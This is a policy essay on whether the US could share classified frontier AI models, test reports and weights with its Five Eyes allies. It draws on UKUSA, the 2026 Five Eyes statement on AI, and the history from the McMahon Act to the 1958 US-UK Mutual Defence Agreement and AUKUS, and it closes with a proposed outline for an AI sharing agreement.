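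Canada, Australia and New Zealand did not start as equals of the two founders, Britain and the United States. The published agreement treats them as neither parties nor outsiders. The founders agreed not to pass them items from each other's agencies without consent, unless the two arranged otherwise. Australia's signals branch in Melbourne was then a joint British, Australian and New Zealand organisation under GCHQ's technical control. The NSA decided which of its tasks were open to direct collaboration, and in special circumstances the NSA and the branch could each withhold material from the other. Later arrangements are mostly secret and may well be more equal. But the published text gives Australia a weaker claim than Britain, and lets either founder end the agreement at any time by giving notice.

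### The Five Eyes warning on frontier AI

The five countries have since extended their cooperation to cyber security, and on 22 June 2026 they issued a joint warning about frontier AI. Six officials signed NSA's *Five Eyes Cyber Security Agencies Statement* (2026): the heads of the national cyber security centres of Australia, Canada, New Zealand and Britain, the NSA's cyber security director, and the acting director of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), a civilian American agency. The Australian copy, from the Five Eyes cyber security agencies (2026), lists the signatories' parent organisations. Every signatory's agency except CISA is either a signals intelligence agency that cooperates under UKUSA or the cyber branch of one.

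The officials expected frontier models to exceed what industry anticipated and to change attack and defence. "The timeline is not years, it is months," they wrote. They asked company boards and other leaders to disconnect systems that don't need to be online, install security updates faster, replace software its makers no longer support, tighten control over who can log in, and rehearse for a breach. They acknowledged that none of this was new. They also urged organisations to use AI in their own defence, for example to find weaknesses earlier and spot unusual behaviour.

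The statement is good evidence that the five governments agree about the danger, since they would be unlikely to have endorsed such a short deadline if one of them thought it alarmist, but it does little to show that they share the means of assessing that danger. The officials named no model and published no test results, so it is unclear whether all five countries had tested frontier models or some had relied on American and British findings. They called their partnership "deep and transparent", but they described sharing information about cyber threats and did not mention access to models.

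This omission was awkward. Berger (2026) notes in *Five Eyes Warns of AI Threat, Urges Companies to Adopt AI* that the warning followed Washington's export controls on Anthropic. The licence requirement of 12 June was still in force, so the NSA was urging organisations in allied countries to defend themselves with AI while another part of the US government kept them from using two of the most capable models.

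The United States sometimes issues AI warnings without its allies. On 8 September the NSA, the FBI and CISA accused Chinese companies of copying American models on an industrial scale, and the NSA (2026) announcement lists no allied agency among the publishers. The allies may have received the evidence privately, but they did not join in the public judgement as they had in June.

### Why membership does not guarantee access

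British or Australian officials could object that this puts too much weight on formal rules. They might say that after eighty years of cooperation, the Americans share almost everything with their closest allies and would share a classified model too. ODNI's rules give this argument some support, because they direct agencies to use restrictive markings as little as possible and strongly encourage RELIDO, which speeds up sharing.

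But NOFORN makes no exception for Five Eyes. Even a cleared GCHQ analyst cannot see NOFORN information until the agency that produced it consents. In 2005 someone at the NSA drafted a directive describing the 1946 agreement with Britain and marked it NOFORN, so membership did not entitle the British to read an American account of their own agreement. The archive entry for NSA's *British - U.S. Communications Intelligence Agreement Memo* (2013) says the draft included policies for unilaterally intercepting the communications of each other's citizens. AP's *Details of Cold War intelligence pact published* had described the agreement as a deal not to spy on one another. The draft may never have become policy, and one document cannot show how often the NSA withholds information from Britain.

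The rules for older intelligence could matter more for AI. If an analyst reuses material from an intelligence report written before 28 June 2010 that has no disclosure marking, ODNI requires the new product to be marked NOFORN unless other guidance applies. For unmarked reports written since then, the default is RELIDO. If officials treated a model as a new intelligence product, training it on the older unmarked reports could make the whole model NOFORN, even if nobody had objected to showing those reports to Britain.

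Access can also narrow for reasons unrelated to allies. Banco and Landay (2026) reported in *Exclusive-US intelligence sharing has fractured under Trump, officials say* that sharing with Congress and between American agencies had slowed and sometimes temporarily stopped.

### A test report and a set of weights

The US agency in the running case has the model's weights and a Secret report on the model's cyber abilities, and its allies might want both. The report is fairly easy to share. Suppose the agency found that the model could break into a type of router that all three governments use. Before sending the report, a disclosure officer would check whether it contained the developer's trade secrets or anything from another department or ally. The officer might also remove the exact prompts that produced the attack, since the allies can protect their routers without them. After approval, the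 officer would mark the report for release to Australia and Britain and send it through government channels to cleared staff.

UKUSA would not oblige the agency to send the report, because a test of an American model is not communications intelligence. But the agencies already know each other and have secure links, and their governments have already agreed how to protect each other's documents. The weights are harder to fit into the five criteria:

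| Criterion | Secret test report | Model weights |
|---|---|---|
| Fits American policy towards the ally | Yes, it helps a close ally to defend itself | Probably, for Britain and Australia |
| A leak would do tolerable damage | A thief would learn what the model can do | A thief would have the model |
| The ally can protect it | Existing systems for secret documents are enough | Someone must inspect the computers and the staff who run them |
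| The United States gains as much as it gives | Allies can fix shared software and send back their own findings | Hard to judge, because nobody knows all the uses of a general-purpose model |
| Officials share only what is needed | An editor can remove passages | Nobody can cut the weights down to one task |

The last criterion is the most difficult. When the United States sells an ally a fighter aircraft, it can keep the factory drawings. But the weights an ally uses to run a model are also all it needs to make more copies. The weights do not reveal everything about how the developer trained the model, but an ally could retrain them for purposes that the US agency never approved.

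Ownership is another obstacle. The agency's model began as a company's commercial product, and the Pentagon's directive forbids officials to disclose a company's proprietary information without its consent unless legislation allows it. The company might refuse to let a second government hold the model, which is its most valuable asset, or might ask to be paid. Export rules could also apply, and the section on AUKUS covers them.

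The Pentagon's rules let foreign experts test classified American equipment that officials have approved for disclosure, normally at an American site or under strict American control. British testers could therefore examine the model in the United States without taking the weights home. To send a single item abroad for testing, the Pentagon must be satisfied that the test will not reveal technology it would refuse to license for manufacture there, which would be hard to establish for a frontier model's weights.

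The British agency wants hosted access, which avoids the problem of copies but not the problem of the training files. Any answer might draw on material marked NOFORN, and only an American official can approve its disclosure. If the model were monitoring British networks around the clock, an official could not read every answer in advance.

A better solution would be to train a separate version for allies, using only files that Britain and Australia may see, with the developer's consent written into the contract. This would suit both sets of rules, since the Pentagon tells its programmes to plan for foreign involvement from the start and ODNI asks agencies to produce reports that allies can read. The allied version might have less information to draw on than the American one, but officials could approve it once for an agreed purpose without worrying that every answer might expose a secret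 from the archives.

Even with this version, the agency could not send Australia the weights through ordinary channels. The two governments would still have to agree on who could retrain the model, who would inspect the computers and what would happen to the copies if relations broke down. The disclosure committee could grant an exception on those terms, or the governments could write them into an agreement for this one project. Neither route would work if the model contained Restricted Data.

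## How Britain lost and regained American nuclear secrets, 1943 to 1958

The special rule for Restricted Data dates from 1946, when Congress cut Britain off from a bomb programme that British scientists had helped to start. Britain regained access twelve years later. The episode is the closest precedent for an ally receiving a decisive American technology, losing it by law and later regaining it.

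Britain initially led the United States in research on the atomic bomb. Brown, in *Historic Barriers to Anglo-American Nuclear Cooperation*, describes how two émigré physicists in Birmingham worked out in 1940 that a moderate amount of uranium-235 would make a bomb. The British government decided in 1941 to build one. President Roosevelt proposed a joint project, but the British thought they were ahead in the science and showed little interest. Within a year the Americans had overtaken them, while wartime Britain lacked the steel and skilled workers even for a pilot plant. The minister in charge of the British project warned Churchill that its early research was "a dwindling asset". By early 1943 American officials saw little need for British help and had stopped nearly all exchange of information.

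### The wartime promises

Churchill and Roosevelt restored the exchange at Quebec on 19 August 1943. The *Quebec Agreement* (1943), published by Atomic Archive, barred each country from using the bomb against the other and required the other's consent before either used it against anyone else or told third parties about it. Churchill let the American president decide what commercial benefit Britain could draw from the work after the war. A Combined Policy Committee of three Americans, two Britons and a Canadian would oversee the project.

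Both governments took these clauses seriously during the war. When the Americans learned in 1944 that Britain had secretly agreed to share nuclear information with France, they objected under the third-party clause, and Britain broke its promise to France. In July 1945 Britain formally consented to the use of the bomb against Japan.

The promise to share information was uneven. Scientists working on the same part of the project in each country would exchange ideas fully. The committee would approve exchanges about the design and operation of large plants case by case, if they helped to finish the bomb sooner. British scientists were central to bomb design at Los Alamos, where four of them led groups. But General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, kept the British and Canadian laboratory in Montreal away from the plutonium reactors at Hanford and from the chemistry of plutonium.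 Britain therefore ended the war knowing much more about how to design a bomb than about how to make the plutonium for one.

In September 1944 Churchill and Roosevelt met at Hyde Park, Roosevelt's home in New York State, and initialled a short memorandum, or aide-mémoire. It provided that "full collaboration" for military and commercial purposes should continue after Japan's defeat "unless and until terminated by joint agreement". Brown writes that Roosevelt never disclosed it to anyone in his government, although a note on the British copy records that Roosevelt's chief of staff, Admiral William Leahy, received a copy to pass to Churchill's scientific adviser.

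After Roosevelt died, American officials could not find their copy. Someone had apparently misfiled it among a naval aide's papers, not knowing that "Tube Alloys" was the code name for the bomb project. Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, had to ask the British for a photograph of it, which he received in July 1945 with Churchill's letter, *Prime Minister Churchill to the Secretary of War (Stimson)*. So the executive branch had the text a year before Congress passed the law that overrode it.

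### The McMahon Act

President Truman narrowed the promises before Congress acted. In November 1945 he signed a memorandum with the British and Canadian prime ministers that called for "full and effective cooperation". Britain then announced that it would build large reactors to make plutonium, and asked for American help. Arneson's State Department memorandum, *Background Information re United States-United Kingdom Atomic Energy Relations*, records the American objections that Britain would be very exposed in a future war, and that the governments would have to register any new agreement with the United Nations, which could upset the talks there on international control.

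In April 1946 Truman told Clement Attlee, the British prime minister, that the phrase covered only basic science and that nobody had told him otherwise when he signed. Attlee replied in June that Britain had helped the American project in the belief that the knowledge gained "would be made freely available", as quoted in *Control of Atomic Weapons*, a newspaper report in Papers Past.

Senator Brien McMahon's bill to put atomic energy under civilian control, already in Congress, at first allowed some exchange of scientific information with other countries. But in February 1946 the public learned of a Soviet spy ring in Canada, and Alan Nunn May, a British physicist in the Montreal laboratory, later went to prison. Brown notes that the bill's "Dissemination of Information" section became "Control of Information". Truman signed the bill on 1 August, twelve days after the House approved it, according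 to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*.

The *Atomic Energy Act of 1946* (Atomic Archive, 1946) prohibited any exchange with other nations on industrial uses of atomic energy until Congress declared that effective international safeguards existed. It protected weapons information through criminal penalties. Anyone who passed on Restricted Data with reason to believe that it would give an advantage to "any foreign nation" could go to prison for ten years, and the Act made no exception for allies. Anyone who did so intending to injure the United States could be executed if a jury recommended it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Security Classification of Information* identifies the Act as the first American statute to set up a programme for restricting information.

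The Act also left the wartime promises without legal force. An international agreement could override the Act only if it was made after the Act became law and was approved by the Senate as a treaty or by Congress as a whole. The Quebec and Hyde Park papers met neither condition.

### What Congress knew

McMahon and his committee did not know that these promises existed. Churchill, back in office, showed McMahon the Quebec Agreement at the British embassy in Washington on 8 January 1952, as he later told the Commons (Hansard, the record of parliamentary debates). When he published the agreement in 1954, Churchill told the Commons that McMahon had replied, "If we had seen this agreement there would have been no MacMahon Act" (Hansard, 1954).

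The story needs some caution, because McMahon had died by then and Churchill was using it to blame Attlee's government for losing the American secrets. McMahon's own public statement, which Churchill also read out, was milder. He confirmed that nobody had told the committee about the agreements when it drafted the law, and thought Congress might now reconsider the whole question.

Telling Congress about the Quebec Agreement earlier might even have hurt Britain. When officials described it to the congressional atomic energy committee in May 1947, members were furious that Britain had a veto over the American bomb and pressed Truman to end the veto. If Congress had learned of the agreement in 1946, it might have made an exception for Britain, or it might have cancelled the agreement a year sooner.

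Attlee told the Commons that Truman's administration had been "fully prepared" to keep its promises until the Act prevented it. Arneson's account of the April 1946 cable contradicts this, at least on plutonium plants. The Act mattered because it took the decision away from the president. Truman could have changed his mind about the November memorandum, but after August neither he nor his successor could resume exchanging weapons information without Congress. By contrast, the Commerce Department could lift its June 2026 restrictions on Anthropic's models on its own.

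The British side was hardly more open. Hansard for 13 April 1954 records Churchill agreeing with Attlee that the War Cabinet had known of an agreement with the Americans but not its details. If the US agency in the running case promised the British agency hosted access in a secret letter, the promise would have much the same weakness as the Hyde Park note. A later president could read it narrowly, and legislators who had never seen it could pass a law that made it worthless.

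### Britain builds its own, and trades uranium

In January 1947 a small group of British ministers secretly decided to make atomic bombs. The main economic ministers were not present. Ernest Bevin, the foreign secretary, argued that Britain could not accept an American monopoly, and wanted a bomb with "the bloody Union Jack on top of it".

The cut-off strengthened the case for a British bomb, but it was not the only cause. Britain had made contingency plans for plutonium production in September 1945, eleven months before the Act. Churchill's scientific adviser had warned him, before the American effort began in earnest, not to leave Britain at the mercy of whoever owned a uranium enrichment plant. Brown lists distrust of the United States, a wish to remain a great power and fear of the Soviet Union as motives. Continued American help might have produced a joint programme, or it might have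 given Britain its own bomb sooner.

Britain still had uranium that the Americans needed. Under a temporary arrangement from 1946, the two countries split new ore equally, and Britain had accumulated about 3,200 tons while the American programme ran short. This led to the modus vivendi of 7 January 1948, an informal arrangement recorded in the minutes of the Combined Policy Committee. It replaced the Quebec Agreement and ended the British veto. The Americans would receive all the uranium from the Belgian Congo for two years, and most of the British stockpile if they needed it. In return, the United States, Britain and Canada would exchange information in agreed areas, as far as their laws allowed.

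Two weeks later, Lovett (1948), in *Statement by the Under Secretary of State (Lovett)*, explained the bargain to the congressional committee, which this time had been told what the administration was doing. He said the exchange of information seemed "heavily loaded in our favor" and "We stand to learn more than we give." Lovett was trying to win over suspicious legislators and may have exaggerated. But Arneson later confirmed that the United States had been more restrictive than Britain wanted in the nine areas of exchange, and that the 1946 Act was the reason.

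### Fuchs and the failed negotiations

By 1949 both governments wanted a more lasting arrangement. The State Department's *A Program for Tripartite Negotiations* (1949), written in May, called for preliminary talks with Britain and Canada, and for the congressional committee's approval before any final agreement. In August the Soviet Union tested its first bomb, years earlier than many Americans had expected, and Britain then pressed for full collaboration, including on weapons. By December the talks had extended to weapons, although Arneson described the American papers as an outline of the general approach rather than formal proposals.

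Klaus Fuchs's arrest in February 1950 stopped the talks. Fuchs led theoretical physics at Harwell, the British atomic research centre. He confessed to giving the Soviet Union secrets he had learned at Los Alamos, where he had gone with the British mission. *Official U.S. Discussions* (1950), a report that week in the New Zealand newspaper The Press, quoted a senator on the congressional committee who said the Americans would have to check whether they had "any secrets left". Other members expected the case to increase opposition to sharing with Britain and Canada. Dean Acheson, then secretary of state, later wrote that the talks went into a "deep freezer from which they did not emerge in my time".

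Two defections then added to Britain's embarrassment. Bruno Pontecorvo, another Harwell physicist, fled to the Soviet Union that October, and Donald Maclean did the same in 1951. Maclean had handled atomic affairs at the Washington embassy and had told the Combined Policy Committee that Britain was going to build atomic weapons.

The larger agreement on weapons was probably not close to succeeding when Fuchs was arrested. In a poll from September 1949, five months before the arrest, 72 per cent of Americans opposed sharing atomic secrets with England, and Washington already had the uranium it wanted. Brown writes that the confession "terminated" the modus vivendi, but Arneson's memorandum, apparently prepared for a 1953 summit in Bermuda, describes that arrangement as still in force, with exchanges continuing in all nine areas. The two governments did lose the larger agreement.

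### Tests, Sputnik and the new law

Britain tested a plutonium bomb off the coast of Western Australia on 3 October 1952. British officials hoped this would impress Washington enough to restore the exchange, but the United States tested a far more powerful thermonuclear device a month later. Congress revised the Atomic Energy Act in 1954, but the changes brought Britain few practical benefits. That April Churchill told the Commons that there was no agreement on exchanging information about the design or production of atomic weapons. In July his government decided to build a hydrogen bomb.

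Cooperation grew first between military planners. In 1956, as British bombers entered service with a few atomic bombs, the US Air Force decided to share some of its nuclear targeting plans with Britain. The talks broke off that autumn during the Suez crisis, when the United States refused to support the British and French attack on Egypt, and resumed early in 1957.

On 4 October 1957 the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first satellite, on a rocket that demonstrated the Soviet lead in missiles. Harold Macmillan, now prime minister, wrote to President Eisenhower to suggest that Britain and the United States pool their efforts. They met in Washington, and on 25 October Eisenhower announced that he would ask Congress to change the law to allow "close and fruitful collaboration". Two weeks later Britain successfully tested a thermonuclear design, and it tested a better one in April 1958. When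 the foreign secretary was asked that month whether Britain was lobbying for repeal of the McMahon Act, he answered that this was a domestic matter for the United States (Hansard, 1958). Eisenhower signed the amended law on 2 July 1958, and the two governments signed the Mutual Defence Agreement the next day.

Accounts differ on why Washington reversed itself. Brown emphasises the shock of Sputnik and Macmillan's skill in using it, helped by his wartime friendship with Eisenhower. The friendship cannot have been enough, because Churchill had known Eisenhower just as well during the war and obtained little from him. Other accounts give more credit to Britain's own weapons. In its short history of the collaboration, Los Alamos National Laboratory attributes the agreement to years of negotiation and the continued development of both countries' programmes.

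The timing suggests that Sputnik was the trigger, since Eisenhower made his promise before Britain had successfully tested a hydrogen bomb, and Britain's 1952 test had no effect on Congress. Sputnik frightened every American ally, but only Britain gained access to weapon designs, because the amended law allowed the United States to share them only with an ally that had already made "substantial progress" in developing atomic weapons. That condition is still in the US Code, and in 1958 only Britain met it. By then the Soviet Union had both atomic and hydrogen bombs, so Congress gave up less of the American lead by sharing the secrets than it would have in 1946.

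The precedent gives an ally shut out of American AI some reason to build a rival model, even an inferior one. But it also suggests that the model might gain the ally nothing until Washington had its own reason to want help.

### Where the comparison with AI is weak

The US government owned the bomb programme. The 1946 McMahon Act transferred its weapons, plants and technical information to a single commission, so Congress could control almost everything Britain wanted by setting that commission's rules. Today's frontier AI models belong to private companies. A similar law for AI would have to bind firms with foreign staff and customers in the allied countries, and those firms would have strong reasons to lobby against it. Until it passed, an ally could also deal with the companies directly, as AISI does.

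AI secrets age much faster than nuclear secrets. What British scientists learned at Los Alamos by 1945 was still useful for Britain's 1952 test, whereas a frontier model can fall behind within months. An ally that lost access would soon be at a disadvantage, and it could not catch up by matching one American achievement, because the Americans would have advanced further by then. But a government also has less reason to keep a secret from its allies for twelve years if the secret is obsolete after two.

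The greatest difference between sharing nuclear secrets and sharing AI is that an ally with a copy of a model's weights would still have a working model after Washington ended the sharing. When the nuclear exchange stopped, Britain had its scientists' knowledge but no plutonium. After deciding in January 1947 to make a bomb, it took almost six years to build the plants and test one.

Because a model's weights can be copied, a spy could also steal the model itself, not just knowledge of how to build it. A Chicago chemist who had worked with Fuchs estimated in 1950 that Fuchs knew enough to advance the Soviet bomb by a year, but Soviet engineers still had to build reactors and make the plutonium. Someone who stole a model's weights would need only enough computers to run them. An American official deciding whether to send weights to London would therefore have more reason than Groves had to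 fear one disloyal employee.

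## How the Mutual Defence Agreement works and what an AI version would need

The 1958 Mutual Defence Agreement (MDA), which restored Britain's access to American nuclear secrets, is still in force. The U.S. Department of Energy's *The U.S.-U.K. Mutual Defense Agreement* (2024) calls it the most comprehensive U.S. agreement of its kind. Most of its terms follow from conditions that Congress wrote into law.

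### The American law behind it

The Atomic Energy Act starts from a ban. Section 141, in the U.S. Code's *Policy of Commission*, prohibits exchanging Restricted Data with other countries until enforceable international safeguards exist against the destructive use of atomic energy, except where section 144 allows it. Nobody has created such safeguards, so any exchange has to fit section 144. Section 91 covers physical transfers, such as weapon parts and reactors. The U.S. Code's *The Public Health and Welfare* title contains both sections, which treat different kinds of military help differently:

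| What the partner would receive | Section | Must the partner have made "substantial progress" in nuclear weapons? |
|---|---|---|
| Data for defence planning, training, assessing enemies and fitting weapons to delivery systems | 144b | No |
| Data on weapons, to improve its own | 144c(1) | Yes |
| Data on military reactors | 144c(2) | No |
| Non-nuclear parts of weapons | 91c(1) | Yes |
| Military reactors and their fuel | 91c(2) and (3) | No |
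| Nuclear material for weapons | 91c(4) | Yes |

Congress thus applied the "substantial progress" test to the help most likely to improve a partner's bombs. Section 144 does not define the phrase, but the congressional atomic energy committee explained in 1958 that a partner needed more than theoretical knowledge or a few tests, and had to be able to make a variety of weapons by itself. A country that passes already has the bomb, so helping it does not create a new nuclear power.

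Two further conditions apply to everything in the table. The partner must be making "substantial and material contributions" to mutual defence, and the President must determine that the cooperation will promote the common defence and security without posing an unreasonable risk to either. For physical transfers, the U.S. Code requires this determination for each proposed arrangement as well as for the cooperation as a whole.

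The most recent amendment to the MDA shows how a president makes the finding. The secretaries of defense and energy sent a joint memorandum on 19 April 2024, and Biden (2024), in *Presidential Determination on the Proposed Amendment to the 1958 Agreement*, agreed with it on 16 July. The White House's *Amendment to the Agreement Between the United States of America* (2024), a letter to Congress, gives the public reasons in a few lines, stating that Britain intended to keep its nuclear forces and commit them to NATO, and that helping it do so would improve both countries' defence. Congress received further material in a classified addendum.

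Under Section 123, the partner must guarantee that it will keep nuclear material physically secure and will not pass material or Restricted Data to unauthorised people or other countries without American consent. After the President approves the text, it goes to Congress for 60 days of continuous session. The foreign affairs committees of both houses must hold hearings, and the armed services committees also receive any military agreement.

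The agreement can then take effect unless Congress has enacted a joint resolution against it, so it does not need a vote of approval. Before 1985 the two houses could block an agreement without the President. According to the U.S. Code, their resolution must now become law, so the President can veto it, and opponents would then need two-thirds of each house to override the veto.

### What the two governments promised

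The International Panel on Fissile Materials' *Agreement Between the Government of the United Kingdom of Great Britain* (2024) compiles the treaty with all its amendments. Under Article I, each government "will" share information, materials and equipment if it judges that doing so is good for its own defence and not unreasonably risky. Neither government can therefore insist on receiving a particular secret.

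Under Article II, the governments jointly decide what information is necessary for defence plans, training, assessing enemies, delivery systems and military reactors. For weapon design information, the supplier decides after consulting the recipient. The supplier's own disclosure procedures apply in both cases.

Article III covers naval propulsion. The original text, in the United Nations Treaty Series' *Agreement for co-operation on the uses of atomic energy* (1959), provided for the sale of one complete submarine propulsion plant, with fuel for ten years. The current text allows further plants, parts and fuel, as the governments agree.

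The 1958 text had no article on weapon parts or on nuclear material for weapons. The governments soon signed a further agreement, which the prime minister announced in Parliament (Hansard, *Atomic Energy Anglo American Agreement*, 1959), and Article III *bis* now covers these transfers. The United States supplies non-nuclear weapon parts, nuclear material and enriched uranium, and Britain supplies nuclear material and equipment in return. Article V forbids either government to hand over a complete weapon, so Britain has to make its own warheads, though it can get American help with nearly every stage.

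Under Article VII of the agreement, Britain may not give a third country American information or equipment unless the United States consents and has met all its own legal requirements for supplying that country directly. Britain may also share information if the United States confirms that it has already given that country the same information. Each government can specify which categories of people may see what it supplies.

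The treaty as a whole ends only if both governments agree, but either can end the exchange of information under Article II by giving one year's notice. Under the 1958 terms, that notice could take effect only after ten years or at the end of any later five-year term, so the exchange is now easier to leave. The recipient must keep protecting what it has received even after the treaty ends. The governments settle disagreements by talking to each other, and neither can take the other to a tribunal.

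Scientists exchange much of the information in joint working groups, each on a technical subject. The treaty does not mention these groups. It requires only that information move through channels "existing or hereafter agreed", so the two governments can create and close groups without amending it. According to Los Alamos National Laboratory, the main participants are Los Alamos itself, the Livermore and Sandia laboratories, and Britain's Atomic Weapons Establishment (AWE). One recent subject has been the W93, a possible American submarine warhead being developed in parallel with a separate British one.

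### What changed in 2024

Only Article III *bis* of the MDA had an expiry date, although news reports sometimes describe the whole treaty as one that used to expire every ten years. The previous version of the article, in the International Panel on Fissile Materials' *Agreement Between the Government of the United Kingdom of Great Britain* (2014), allowed transfers of materials and parts only before 31 December 2024. The governments extended this date about once a decade and updated other articles at the same time.

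The Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office's *Amendment to the Agreement between the Government of the United Kingdom* (2024) deleted the expiry date, so the whole treaty now lasts indefinitely. The amendment also widened the naval article from submarines to all naval vessels and let Britain send propulsion technology to the United States as well as receive it. The governments may now also exchange export-controlled technology and sensitive unclassified information. Britain no longer has to indemnify the United States for accidents involving American reactors. Instead, according to the Ministry of Defence's *Explanatory Memorandum on the Amendment to the Agreement*, the recipient waives its claims against the supplier.

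The loss of the expiry date troubled the House of Lords International Agreements Committee, which examines treaties. In the transcript of its hearing, *Amendments to the UK-US mutual defence agreement* (2024), Ministry of Defence official Joe Pitt-Rashid called many of the changes "housekeeping". Under questioning, he agreed to stop using the word and conceded that keeping the review would be no great disadvantage. The committee asked for a government report on the MDA every ten years to replace the lost opportunity for scrutiny, according to UK Parliament's *UK's nuclear deterrence capabilities examined by Lords Committee* (2024).

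That opportunity had been limited. During an earlier renewal, BASIC's *US-UK nuclear weapons collaboration under the Mutual Defence Agreement* (2004) complained that the government had refused time for a full parliamentary debate. In 2024, the amendment could take effect unless either house objected by 23 October. The Arms Control Association's *UK, U.S. Seek Indefinite Extension of Nuclear Cooperation Pact* reported that seven members of Parliament asked for a debate because they thought the extension broke the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. The government replied that the MDA transfers no weapons. The amendment came into force on 14 November.

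### Australia's narrower agreements

In 2021, Britain and the United States decided to help Australia acquire nuclear-powered submarines. Article VII of the MDA required American approval before Britain could pass on what it had learned from the Americans, and American law required a separate agreement with Australia. Biden (2021) submitted the first such agreement that December under section 123, in *A Message to the Congress on the Agreement*. It came into force in February 2022 and allowed the three governments to exchange information about naval reactors, but not to transfer the reactors.

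A second agreement replaced it in January 2025. This one permits the transfer of reactors, parts and fuel, but only fuel inside "complete, welded power units", according to the Congressional Research Service's *AUKUS Nuclear Cooperation* (2026). A British naval officer told the Lords committee that Australia should never need to open them. The agreement covers only propulsion and expires in 2075. Under a separate understanding that is not legally binding, helping Australia must not weaken the British and American navies' own programmes.

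Australia did not have to pass the "substantial progress" test, because Congress had left reactors out of it. It could never have passed, since it has no nuclear weapons and has promised not to acquire any. American law does require other protections from a partner without nuclear weapons. The United States must be able to demand its nuclear equipment back if Australia explodes a nuclear device or ends its inspection agreement with the International Atomic Energy Agency.

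In the running case, the Australian agency might ask for something similar to a welded reactor. American engineers would put the model's weights in a sealed computer that Australian staff could use but not open. But a right of return would be much less useful for AI, because returning the computer would not prove that nobody had copied the weights.

### An outline for AI

The outline below is original. It adapts the MDA to AI, and it does not come from any government or published proposal.

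The executive branch can already share ordinary classified information with Britain, so an AI agreement would not need a new statute. Congress had to change the law in 1958 only because it had banned sharing nuclear information in 1946. A statute would still be useful because it could exempt transfers under the agreement from export licensing. The Commerce Department could then no longer cut off a British agency with a letter, as it cut off foreign users of Anthropic's models in June 2026. Congress could copy the permissions in section 144 of the Atomic Energy Act without copying the ban in section 141, which would make a whole field of commercial research secret if applied to AI.

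The existing MDA could probably cover some AI transfers. Article II covers classified information and export-controlled technology related to atomic secrets, so Los Alamos could perhaps send AWE a model it had trained to help design warheads. The 2024 amendment also confirmed that the treaty's purposes include the security of the two countries' nuclear laboratories and factories, which might cover a model that detects intruders in AWE's networks. But the British agency in the running case wants to protect government networks in general, most of which have nothing to do with nuclear weapons.

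Congress could apply the "substantial progress" test to AI by asking whether the ally has trained a frontier model of its own. It is unclear whether Britain would pass. Google DeepMind trains frontier models and has its headquarters in London, but its parent company is American, and the "fully sovereign" British model is still a plan. In 1958 the British government ran its own weapons programme, so nobody had to decide whether a company's achievements counted as the country's. The test would also encourage allies to build rival models just to qualify.

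For most purposes, it would be better to test whether an ally can protect what it receives. The exception is joint development, where the reasoning of 1958 still applies, because sharing training methods with a country that can already train large models does less to spread the ability. The agreement could therefore set a different condition for each form of sharing, much as the Atomic Energy Act does:

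| Form of sharing | How the agreement would carry it | What the ally would have to show |
|---|---|---|
| Threat warnings | Not at all, since intelligence and military channels already exist | Nothing new |
| Evaluation results | Under the main text | That it can protect secret documents |
| Hosted access | Under the main text, with a list of agencies and permitted uses | That it controls who uses the model and what they do with the answers |
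| Copy of the weights | Under a separate annex for each model, with its own presidential finding | That its computers and staff have withstood a test by American security experts |
| Joint development | Under a separate agreement for each project | That people under its own jurisdiction have trained a large model |

Officials would have to repeat the tests every year or so. Britain's progress in 1958 still satisfies the Atomic Energy Act, but an ally near the AI frontier in 2026 could be far behind it by 2028. The ally's computer security could also weaken, or fail to keep pace with better attacks.

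The table departs from the MDA by allowing the transfer of a finished product. The MDA lets the United States help Britain design a warhead but not give it one. A finished AI model could be safer to share than the method for training it, if the ally can keep the model secure, because newer models will overtake it. The training method, which the London laboratory wants, may remain useful for longer.

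*Permitted use and onward transfer.* The MDA generally limits the recipient to using what it receives for defence planning in the interests of both countries. A general-purpose model would need a more precise list of permitted uses, such as finding software flaws, defending named networks or translating intelligence reports. The receiving agency would also have to promise not to let a third government use the model. If a British agency ran a query for an Australian colleague and sent back the answer, that would count as onward transfer unless the United States had also approved Australia.

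Mixed contributions would be harder to handle for AI than for nuclear material. Under the MDA, if American nuclear material can no longer be told apart from Britain's own, Britain may use it for another purpose as long as it keeps an equivalent amount for the original one. That works because one kilogram of plutonium is much like another of the same grade. If the British agency retrained an American model on British intelligence reports, it could not set aside an equivalent amount of either country's contribution. The simplest rule would treat the retrained model as a secret of both countries, which neither could share without the other's consent. The agreement should also bar the recipient from training other models on the shared model's answers without permission.

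Article IX of the Mutual Defence Agreement requires the recipient to share rights in inventions it derives from the supplier's secrets, including a free licence for defence use. If an AI agreement copied this clause, the United States could claim a model that a British agency had retrained, along with the British secrets in it. The governments could instead agree to share fixes for security flaws and dangerous behaviour, but let each keep the versions it trained on its own files.

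The two governments amended the MDA ten times between 1958 and 2024, about once every six or seven years. An AI agreement that named particular models would be out of date within months. The main text should therefore contain only lasting promises, such as those on security, onward transfer and notice. Officials could list models, agencies and permitted uses in annexes and revise these every six months. The MDA already allows lesser agreements of this kind, provided they do not contradict it.

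Annexes that transfer weights should expire after two years unless both governments renew them. Expiry should stop new transfers but not automatically switch off a model that a hospital or an air defence unit is using. A full review of the agreement every three years, with a public report to Congress and Parliament, would restore the scrutiny that the MDA lost in 2024.

A year's notice of termination, as in the MDA, would give an ally time to replace a hosted model. The supplier would need a faster way to suspend access after a theft or a serious security failure, but should have to state the reason in writing. The recipient's duty to protect what it received would continue after the agreement ended, as it does under the MDA.

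*Private developers.* In the original MDA, the US government promised to authorise "a person" to sell Britain a submarine reactor, rather than to sell one itself. The sale had to be on terms acceptable to Washington, and under the treaty's definitions the "person" could be a company. An AI agreement could work the same way. The governments would agree on security and permitted use, and the developer would sign a contract with the ally covering price, technical support and liability.

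Unless the US government owns a model outright, the developer should have to consent, preferably in its original contract, before anyone sends the weights abroad. Without this rule, developers would have good reason to refuse classified work, although the rule could also let a company veto cooperation between allies. The company should have no veto over sharing warnings and test results, because an ally may need them urgently to protect itself.

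Developers could also take part in joint working groups like those under the MDA. A group on model testing might include AISI, its American counterpart and the companies whose models they test. Another group could compare attacks on the computers that hold the weights. Some sessions would have to include only government staff, so that companies don't see their competitors' secrets.

### A treaty or a memorandum

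The governments could put most of this outline in a memorandum of understanding, which is usually not legally binding, as they did for AI testing in 2024. Alternatively, they could make a binding agreement with its own American statute, as they did with the MDA. The MDA is a treaty in Britain, but the agreement did not need the two-thirds Senate vote that the US constitution requires for treaties, because section 123 provides another route.

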